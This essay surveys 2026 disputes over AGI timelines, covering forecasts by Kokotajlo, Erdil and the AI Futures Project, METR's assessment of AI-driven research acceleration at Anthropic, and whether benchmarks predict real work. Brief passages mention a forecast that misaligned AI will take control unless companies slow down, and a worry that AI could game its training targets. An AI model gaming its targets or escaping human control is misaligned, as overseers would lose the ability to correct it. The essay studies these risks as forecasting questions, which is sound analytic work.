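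Mathematics may not count as "science". In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász places pure mathematics on the border between science and art, because it isn't experimental. Cutts thinks AI is making it more like a science. She writes that mathematicians used to be both telescope and astronomer, and that AI is changing this. One could reply that the essay meant only experimental science, but this would be more convincing if the essay had made the exception in advance.

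They most likely meant an AI that conducts its own research, from choosing a question to judging the answer, since their definition of strong AGI emphasizes working autonomously. If so, the prediction still stands. If they meant only that AI wouldn't do most of the thinking behind a result that experts had tried and failed to reach, the prediction was proved wrong more than two years before its deadline.

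Lifland and colleagues have in effect abandoned the prediction on either reading. They expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If a company would rather rely on AI researchers than on the best human ones, its AI makes discoveries in at least one science, AI research. A new version of the prediction should specify what the AI starts with, how much people may help it, and who decides whether the result is new.

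### Opponents can make the same mistake

A prediction that opposing forecasters share can seem more reliable, because people with different theories and biases appear to have checked it independently.

Agreement between forecasters is evidence that they are right only if one could have been wrong without the other. Suppose two forecasters each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are independent, they will be right about 94% of the time when they agree. But if both rely on the same assumption and are wrong only when it is false, they will always agree and still be right only 80% of the time, so their agreement adds nothing to what either forecast shows alone.

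Both sides of the Asterisk essay assumed that when AI automated one part of the research process, another part would limit the pace. They therefore expected total progress to accelerate, "but not dramatically so", until strong AGI arrived.

METR's November report on Anthropic cast doubt on this assumption. METR thought the company's pace had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Whether or not that speedup is "dramatic", it led people who already expected AI to speed up research a great deal to bring their forecasts forward.

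The authors may also have given too much weight to AI's unreliability. They expected AI to keep making occasional bad mistakes that no person would make, but still to be useful wherever people could check its work. Mathematics is an extreme example of such work, because a model can make thousands of errors on the way to a proof as long as the proof checker Lean accepts the final version. AI could therefore prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be unreliable at tasks that are harder to check, such as planning a trip.

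Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress too. When a whole field tends to err in the same direction, agreement between two of its members is weak evidence, even if they are opponents.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Kokotajlo and Erdil have more in common than the two sides of the joint essay do. In their conversation on Patel's podcast, published on November 27, 2026, they used the same concept of a software-only intelligence explosion and disagreed mainly about its probability. Erdil said the same question separates him from Paul Christiano.

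Erdil described an explosion in which the feedback loop continues through many factors of ten before it fades, and a company might make about 10 years of progress in six months. He gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and put Kokotajlo's figure at over 50%.

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot after that. As progress speeds up, he expects many weaknesses of current AI, such as needing so much data to learn, to disappear fairly quickly.

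Patel's written summary is looser than what the two men said. It gives Erdil's probability as "around 20%" for an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil had given a range, and 20% was the top of it. His three years also run until late November 2029, about 11 months longer than Patel's version. If the chance is the same every month, 10–20% over three years is only about 7–14% by the end of 2028. (Patel's version also describes a slightly different event. AI might come to outperform every expert without a software-only explosion, and that possibility would push the number back up.)

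The summary also describes Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence in 2027. He was more cautious in his opening remarks, where he applied "slightly more likely than not" only to automating AI research. For superintelligence to arrive that year, progress would also have to accelerate sharply and soon enough. If he gave 55% to full automation in 2027 and 70% to a sharp acceleration afterwards, the chance of both would be under 40%, even before allowing for the time the acceleration would take.

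During the conversation, Kokotajlo also corrected Patel for introducing him as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo said he doesn't think that is likely in the next couple of years. He thinks people will probably lose control and misaligned AI will be in charge unless AI companies slow down substantially.

They all wanted a workable plan for either outcome, and they agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if making superintelligence go well will take a global treaty. They disagreed about how well AI will treat people once it far exceeds them in numbers and ability, and about how reassuring it is that current AI is mostly nice. Erdil also thinks it is too early to pause AI development.

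At the end they made predictions for 2027. According to Patel, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots doing simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

Erdil's laundry prediction is bold for someone whose median for full automation is 2040. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) calls laundry "the real test". *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026), published six days after the podcast, reported that robots were only just learning to fold a single towel. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* says robots also struggle with simple tasks such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables. Erdil expects a lot from AI in the next year, and his late date for full automation doesn't reflect a general doubt that AI will improve.

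Erdil has also moved closer to Kokotajlo since 2025. According to the description of *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), a podcast episode with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the pair's timelines were "2045+" and they didn't find an intelligence explosion plausible. Nineteen months later, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, and he put the chance of an intelligence explosion at up to one in five.

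### When the gap should change what people do

If two people would take the same action at 15% and at 50%, they don't need to settle which number is right. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the explosion happened. Someone who gives the explosion a probability of p expects the precaution to save p × L, so it is worth taking if p is greater than C/L.

If the precaution costs 5% of the loss it would prevent, both Kokotajlo and Erdil should take it, because even the bottom of Erdil's range is 10%. If it costs between 20% and 50% of the loss, Kokotajlo should take it and Erdil shouldn't. Between 10% and 20%, Erdil's decision depends on which figure in his range he uses.

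Patel's rounding could also matter for a precaution that protected against an explosion only until the end of 2028, at a cost of 15% of the loss the explosion would cause. A reader who took Erdil's probability to be 20% would conclude that Erdil should support the precaution, while one who used the 7–14% estimate would conclude that he shouldn't.

L is the loss that the precaution would prevent, which may be much less than the total damage. For example, an emergency plan might cost 3% of the total damage but prevent only 10% of it. The ratio of cost to L is then 30%, so the two men would disagree about a plan that looked cheap enough to both when its cost was compared with the total damage.

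People who share a probability can therefore still disagree about a policy because they disagree about the ratio C/L. Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026) that the stakes of over-regulating AI are "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulating it. If she is right about C/L, Erdil's 10% is more than enough to justify strict regulation.

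A pause is a much more disruptive precaution than an emergency plan. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The subtitle of the Kokotajlo and Erdil episode gives an argument for waiting: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." This argument is about how much a pause would achieve, so someone could accept it and still give the explosion a 50% chance.

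Christiano proposes a narrower pause. In his own interview with Patel, he argued that AI companies should stop making algorithmic progress until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. He estimates a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, which would put him just above a 30% threshold, on the same side as Kokotajlo.

The rule compares acting now with never acting. Someone near the threshold may do better to wait for clearer evidence, as long as there would still be time to act on it. Counting on that time is risky if progress might accelerate as suddenly as Kokotajlo expects.

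### Whether the two worldviews have a middle ground

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a real compromise between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* is surprisingly hard to find, though Erdil's forecast looks like one. They regard each as a coherent worldview whose assumptions, vocabulary and interpretation of evidence support one another, so combining parts of both may lead to contradictions. For the same reason, they think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong.

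The two sides give examples of how they talk past each other. When the *AI 2027* team asks what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it will look much like 2025. When asked about 2035 or 2045, they decline to answer because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already hold the other worldview.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, considers AI's ability to improve itself a crux and was surprised that they hardly mention it. They disagree, because they think the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI, so improving its design can't remove them. But they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement.

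The joint essay mostly supports their argument. Its authors agreed about the years before their two accounts diverge but never produced a shared account of what happens afterwards. They also agreed that strong AGI in the next decade wouldn't be a normal technology, but that follows almost directly from the definition of strong AGI, because an AI that can adapt as well as the best people can also move on to new tasks as well as they can. Narayanan and Kapoor added that if strong AGI does arrive that soon, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

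The two sides also interpret new results differently. *AI 2027* moved its forecasts earlier because of METR's report. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their view, because they predict slow effects on society even if AI improves quickly. By that reasoning, the Riemann proof hardly weakens their thesis, even though it counts against a prediction they signed.

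A forecaster can hold an intermediate position without being inconsistent, as Erdil does. He divides his probability between a future with a software-only explosion and one without, rather than mixing two accounts of how AI will change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, though they don't give a probability. Erdil and Kokotajlo talked easily, but they already agreed on what an explosion would be, so their conversation is weak evidence that Kokotajlo and Narayanan could talk as easily.

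Someone who gives 60% probability to Narayanan and Kapoor's worldview and 40% to Kokotajlo's should look for plans that work tolerably well under either, rather than plan for a world halfway between them, which neither side expects. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, applies this test to plans for AI. He rejects any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and any plan that fails if the crucial events come later.

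Narayanan and Kapoor consider common ground on policy more important than agreement in beliefs, and both sides could support most of the policies in the Asterisk essay. Independent audits and whistleblower protections are a small burden compared with a catastrophe, and they are useful even if AI turns out to be a normal technology. An immediate pause is harder to justify to both sides because, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it would delay AI's benefits when there was no intelligence explosion to prevent.

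## The dispute over AI speeding up its own research

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI will soon speed up AI research enough to set off a software-only intelligence explosion. Such an explosion would begin with AI that helps people write code. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project quantified that stage using a model with only three inputs.

### Three inputs and a date

The model dates the Automated Coder (AI that its developer would keep over its human programmers) by extrapolating coding uplift, meaning the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so Lifland and colleagues subtract 1 to get the part that AI adds, and assume that this part keeps doubling at a steady rate:

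months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2x, a required uplift of 20x, and a doubling time of five months. The part that AI adds, which is the uplift minus 1, must grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028 when counted from August 2026.

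The evidence on how much AI was already raising productivity was thin and contradictory. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4x. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, which probably implies more for coding alone.

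The table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time. The eight-month doubling time is hypothetical, and the other alternatives are figures the team considered.

| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4x, as in Anthropic's survey | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now is 1.2x, the top of METR's range | 33 | May 2029 |
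| Uplift now is 1.04x, the bottom of METR's range | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| Uplift needed is 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The uplift needed is the hardest input to observe, but it matters least, because going from 20x to 32x takes less than one extra doubling. Someone who thinks that uplift is 1.2x now, must reach 32x and doubles every eight months gets June 2031, which is 37 months later than Kokotajlo's date. Made one at a time, the three changes would add delays totaling about 28 months. The combined delay is longer because the slower doubling time also applies to the extra doublings.

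The doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the reported benefit doubled about every two months. The team lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of the long-run trend, and Kokotajlo went to five months out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's judgement. The AI Futures Project argues that exaggeration by staff wouldn't distort the doubling time much if it stayed constant. If everyone triples the benefit they report, the number of doublings does stay the same. But the 1.25x was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4x was a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the rise may come from the change of method. In May, METR (2026) had also judged an Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence about risk, partly because of its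 small sample and the way it framed the questions.

### Three authors with one model

The three authors start from the same model, but each has different inputs and adjusts the result for whatever they think the model leaves out. These were their full forecasts for the Automated Coder in August, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
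|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters' 10th percentiles are within five months of each other, their medians are about two years apart, and their 90th percentiles span 40 years. The three-input formula can't easily produce a date as late as October 2070. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, it would need a doubling time of about ten years, and nobody thinks that is the current rate. Lifland's late dates mostly reflect the chance that the trend breaks or the model is wrong.

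He has some reason to expect that. While he was working on *AI 2027*, the team's earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, but he set his own median at 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. He also worries that training data may improve more slowly than algorithms. Halstead thought the model was overconfident in giving a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he lowered these to 60% and 80%. One of his concerns is that AI may become skilled enough to do the coding before companies can trust it with the work.

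Kokotajlo adjusted the model's output by only a month. He was impressed that two other methods of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on METR's time horizons and the other on the leading AI company's revenue, gave nearly the same date as coding uplift. He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they implied, but the team acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that fit their existing views. All three methods also extrapolate a recent trend, so a general slowdown in AI progress would make all three estimates too early.

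His median is November 2027, six months earlier than the May 2028 his inputs give in the simple formula. The full model lets the doubling time shorten as AI takes over more of the work, and it includes the effect of AI research on AI progress.

### When progress feeds on itself

The feedback loop has three steps, which Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines one by one:

1. Better AI supplies more research labour, because a company can run more copies and each does better work.
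2. More labour produces more research, but less than in proportion. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and these experiments need computing power.
3. More research produces better AI, but each improvement takes more work than the last, because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how strong each step is. Economists study innovation with models of this kind, and a simple version gives an exact condition. Suppose that AI does all the research and the hardware is fixed. Call software twice as efficient when a company can get the same AI from half the computing power, and define three numbers:

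- *m* is how many times the research labour doubles when software efficiency doubles. If the company just runs twice as many copies, *m* is 1, and if the copies are also smarter, it is higher.
- *a* is how many times research output doubles when labour doubles and computing power for experiments doesn't grow. If labour and experiments matter equally, *a* is 0.5.
- *b* is how many doublings of research output it takes to keep up the same pace after each doubling of efficiency, because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

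Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(*m* × *a* − *b*). Progress accelerates if *m* × *a* is greater than *b* and slows if it is smaller. If the two are equal, efficiency grows at a constant exponential rate.

For example, suppose *m* = 1, *a* = 0.5, and the first doubling takes six months. If *b* is 0.3, each doubling is quicker than the last, and ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take just under three years. If *b* is 0.7, each doubling is slower than the last, and the same improvement takes ten years. Nobody has measured these numbers well enough to say which case is closer to reality.

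*a* and *b* also won't stay constant. When a company has many more good ideas than it can test, extra labour adds very little, so *a* falls. As software approaches whatever limits it has, *b* rises. Every software-only explosion therefore fades eventually, and people who accept the loop can still disagree about how far it would go first. Even a loop that fades from the start could bring a large jump. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress much faster than it is today, whether or not progress then kept accelerating.

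### Hardware, data and the world outside the lab

Erdil's case for long timelines starts from the second step. In their 2025 podcast episode, he and Tamay Besiroglu argued that large advances in AI had come with huge increases in computing power, and that a surge of research effort without more hardware and data would achieve much less than people imagine. Erdil now thinks an explosion is more likely than he did then, but still unlikely over the next three years.

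The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. The AI Futures Project includes "research taste", meaning skill at choosing what to try, in its model and assumes that the best human researchers have about four times as much of it as the median researcher. According to Halstead, Anthropic's Opus 5 model matched human experts in research taste in preliminary results from the evaluation group P-Zero Research, though only on tasks where someone can check the answer.

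Davidson thinks the hardware objection could still hold despite this reply. Some algorithms may be useful only in very large models, in which case even researchers with good taste wouldn't find them through small experiments. Progress would then be much slower if the computing power used for training stopped growing.

Another objection, which Cindy Wu made in response to an essay by Patel, is that most of the work in building AGI is turning fuzzy goals into training targets that are precise and that the AI can't game. Patel replied that AI research already has good measures of general progress, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly an AI masters a new video game, and how many open mathematical problems it can solve.

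He also thinks AI researchers can improve training data without being experts in anything else. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) than better designs did. The data had improved mostly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. This is good evidence that an AI researcher could do much of that work. But the comparison covers only pretraining, and a model learning to run a factory or a political campaign may need feedback that takes months to arrive.

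Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader version of this objection, arguing that slow real-world learning and slow adoption will hold AI back. If they are right, a company could automate all of its own research and still not have an AI that can replace a lawyer.

Patel answers that narrow research has repeatedly led to general improvements. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, then found them useful in many other fields. He agrees that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and complains that it can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor. But he expects AI researchers to fit as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6 into a single year, and thinks this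 would produce an AI that is general in the way people are.

Christiano takes a similar view in his interview with Patel. He thinks an AI trained entirely inside a data center could still be so capable that people would have little chance of competing with it, and that a superintelligence would be good at learning from real-world experience. If so, it wouldn't need to know a lawyer's job in advance, because it could learn it quickly.

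These replies are stronger against the claim that AI can't learn such jobs than against the claim that adoption is slow. Even an AI that learned law in a week would need clients to trust it and courts to allow it. Both men also assume that AI research will produce AI that learns from little experience, which is a reasonable extrapolation but hasn't happened yet.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

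Until November, outsiders had to argue about this with little data from inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first detailed look inside one of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, was at Anthropic from mid-August until late October. The team held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

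METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With unreleased models included, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

There are several ranges around this estimate, and they cover different kinds of uncertainty:

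| Estimate | Speed relative to before | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, central estimate | 1.9x | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5x to 2.8x | Statistical noise in that estimate |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x | Different reasonable ways to analyse the scores |
| All developers' models | 1.4x | The same trend with other companies included |
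| METR's overall judgement | About 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising | Everything METR saw, including unpublished evidence |

The 1.4x figure is a reason not to treat "twice as fast" as settled. METR suggests two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Whether progress seems to have sped up also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a one-off jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change of pace. METR's evaluation of public models two weeks later does little to clarify the trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)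 reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

METR guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stressed how uncertain this was. It thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

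Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI and its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. It warned that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, so even the full report might not have convinced everyone.

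Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

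### Why a doubling implies so much help

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimates this speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts from the fact that AI progress comes from better software and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If compute still contributes one, software must contribute three to double the total to four, so software progress has to triple. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

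Software progress also depends on more than research labour. If labour and experiments are equally important, as in the example with *a* = 0.5, labour must rise by the square of the speedup, so going two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. Because ideas are being used up faster, the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates around 10x, which she calls "very uncertain", and notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported 12x. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes outside, which is worth far more than hiring nine colleagues for each of them.

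Anyone who trusts METR's estimate should conclude that AI is helping researchers enormously, but people who find a tenfold speedup absurd have a reason to doubt that AI caused the doubling.

### How AI Futures moved to 2027

METR's two main numbers are enough to reproduce the 1.7x speedup that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI in their November update. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. Adding it to the original pace of 1 gives 1.7x. (Starting from the rounder figure of 2x gives 1.8x, or 1.7x if the 80% applies to the logarithm of the speedup.)

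The same calculation gives a speedup of only 1.3x when applied to the estimate for all developers. That is within the 1.15x to 1.3x range Greenblatt had expected for this year, so by that measure AI's contribution is hardly surprising. Nearly all of the report's surprise depends on Anthropic's internal scores being a better guide than the trend across companies.

METR's estimate of the speedup greatly surprised the AI Futures Project, whose model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. *AI Futures Model* (2025), the December version, had put full coding automation three to five years later than the team's previous model did. A significant reason was that the team had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. METR's estimate suggests that this correction went too far.

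The team then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty in the inputs |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
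| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027, depending on how much automation there was a year ago |
| Use a simple model by Davidson that assumes a software-only explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match 1.7x in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

Most of the extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from automation, so the dates they predict could be too late. But the self-reported figures may be too high, and several methods depend on data from Anthropic. If the company's progress this year was unusual, or its measurements were inaccurate, those methods would all be wrong.

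The last method also has a weakness. The team ran the model many times with different inputs and discarded every run that didn't reach a speedup of 1.7x by November. This is a sensible way to learn from a surprise if the model's structure is right. But the model had given that result a probability of under 4%, which is also evidence that its structure is wrong. If it is wrong, the remaining runs may match November for the wrong reasons. When the team also required a speedup of 1.2x in May, the predicted date moved later, because growth is slower in runs that match both months than in most runs that match only November. The team looked for where the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and invited corrections.

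Their forecasts changed substantially. In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030. By November he thought the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that others were surprised. He changed his own view only slightly, because people inside the companies had been warning about short timelines for some time, and Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x in a document published six weeks earlier.

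### Other explanations for the speedup

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most detailed case against this reading. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first but later changed his mind.

Tadepalli's main alternative explanation is faster growth in the computing power researchers use to test ideas. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. According to a model by Greenblatt, if experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic would have been crazy not to give its researchers more compute as AI made them more productive.

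This makes it harder to say what "caused by AI" means. If Anthropic bought more hardware for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is in one sense responsible for the whole speedup. But a software-only explosion has to run on a roughly fixed stock of hardware. A company can move computing power from other uses into experiments only until it has none left to move.

Tadepalli also doubts the 12x speedup Anthropic's staff reported. The figure comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, in which people chose an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculates that even a 7x speedup would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experimental compute, than give up frontier AI. He suspects the researchers themselves would disagree.

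OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers a speedup of only about 1.3x, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. But this compares the newest AI with a slightly older one and leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the benefit over no AI must be greater than 1.3x. The answers still make 12x hard to believe.

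The choice between these figures matters a great deal to the three-input model. With Kokotajlo's other inputs and a start in November 2026, an uplift of 12x puts the Automated Coder in March 2027, while 1.3x puts it in May 2029. (The polls and OpenAI's question were about research work in general, so neither number is a clean measure of coding uplift.)

Tadepalli's two explanations don't fully account for METR's central estimate of 1.9x. Multiplying the 1.24x from experiments by about 1.1x from AI gives a speedup of roughly 1.4x, which is well short of that figure, though it happens to match METR's estimate for all developers. He thinks AI helped more than OpenAI's survey implies, but not by much. If he is right, part of the measured doubling must come from noise, Anthropic's scores, or something else that made progress easier.

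There is some evidence for the last of these. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post about the jump in ability with Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the gains it could identify came from human research rather than AI assistance. The company had interviewed the people involved, who used an earlier and weaker generation of models. This fits METR's view that AI was not the main cause at first. But Anthropic said this was the evidence it was least able to share, so outsiders have to take its word that people caused the jump and that AI has kept up the pace since.

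Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is Google DeepMind's progress. If better internal AI were the key to faster research, companies with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind, yet DeepMind's newest Gemini models have caught up on public benchmarks. He accepts that a gap may remain between the companies' unreleased models. DeepMind could also have made up for weaker internal AI with more hardware, so its progress is only modest evidence against a large speedup from AI.

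### What a doubled pace leaves open

Davidson considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he expected, but weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. People tend to draw both conclusions from the report together.

Davidson now thinks the loop's first step, from better AI to more research labour, is much stronger than he had thought, because Anthropic seems to have gained a great deal of labour from about two years' worth of ordinary progress. He thinks the second step, from labour to research, is only slightly stronger. Progress doubled without any faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless on its own. But he finds it plausible that limited computing power has a milder effect, capping progress at several times today's pace, and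 a doubling is too small to test that. The last step, from research to better AI, also looks a little stronger to him, since some of the recent progress came more easily than he expected.

In the formula, Davidson has raised his estimate of *m* a lot and of *a* slightly, and lowered his estimate of *b* slightly. All three make an explosion more likely, but METR didn't measure whether *m* × *a* exceeds *b*. Anthropic's hardware was still growing, people were still doing much of the research, and AI was taking over more of the work each month. Progress can speed up for a while under those conditions even if the loop would fade once automation was complete. Davidson thinks it "could still go either way", and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

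METR's report has even less bearing on what happens outside AI research. Tadepalli observes that people with long timelines usually doubt the step from an AI superhuman at AI research to one that beats experts at everything else, because the broader AI may need data nobody can collect in a lab. The AI Futures Project's model treats that step as one more milestone of AI research. The AECI can't settle this because it measures progress on well-specified tasks. A model can improve twice as fast on those without improving twice as fast at work where a good result can't be defined exactly.

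## The dispute over whether test scores predict real work

Suppose an AI scores 95% on a test of handling insurance claims. Several more things must happen before AI does most of this work across the economy:

1. The AI has to be as good at the job as it is at the test. Real claims come with missing documents and upset customers, which a test may leave out.
2. It has to be reliable on rare cases, since one badly handled claim can cost more than the AI saves on a hundred ordinary ones.
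3. An insurer has to fit it into the organisation, by giving it access to records, deciding who answers for its mistakes and changing what the remaining staff do.
4. Most other insurers have to do the same.

Two forecasters can agree about the test score and disagree about everything else, as the two sides of the Asterisk essay did about benchmarks. If automation requires four steps, one after another, a forecaster who allows six months for each expects it in two years, and one who allows five years for each expects it in 20.

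### From time horizons to jobs

METR's time horizons are among the test results that AGI forecasters quote most. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. It found that the best models at the time, such as OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes at a 50% success rate. Many people have since shared the chart of rising horizons as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes that reading.

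In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded for 80,000 Hours in July, Rob Wiblin accepts that the best models often complete tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. But he thinks METR's chart can make AI seem closer to replacing staff than it is. The tasks are well specified and test coding and similar work, which AI does best. A 50% success rate is too low for a company that wants to replace people. The people METR timed were also new to the code, and an employee who knew it well might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time.

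How much this matters depends on whether the trend continues. A 20-hour horizon might be only two hours when measured against the experienced employee. Wiblin reports that horizons have been doubling every four months, and at that rate they grow tenfold in about 13 months, so the correction would delay a forecast by only about a year. The delay would be much longer for a forecaster who expects progress to slow.

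### How errors accumulate

An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will usually fail at a job with 100 steps if its errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Its chance of getting every step right is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The AI is much more likely to finish correctly if it can correct its errors. If it notices and fixes half of its mistakes, only 0.5% of steps go wrong for good, and the chance of finishing correctly rises to 61%. If it fixes nine in ten, the chance is 90%. Programmers can run their code to see whether it works, but a lawyer may not find out about a badly drafted clause for years.

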